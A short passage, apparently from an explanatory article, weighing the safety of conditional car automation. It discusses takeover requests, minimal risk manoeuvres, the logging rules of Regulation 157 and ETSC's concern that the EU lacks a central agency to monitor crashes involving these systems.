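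Conditional automation looks safer than that alternative, provided that most requests come early and the fallback stop works. It looks worse than a car that never needs its driver, but few private buyers have that choice. The strongest objection to keeping it is that nobody has published enough road data to show how often the stops happen or how they end. Regulation 157 requires cars to record each takeover request, its cause, and each minimal risk manoeuvre. ETSC points out that the European Union has no central agency to monitor crashes involving these systems, so much of that information may never leave the car.
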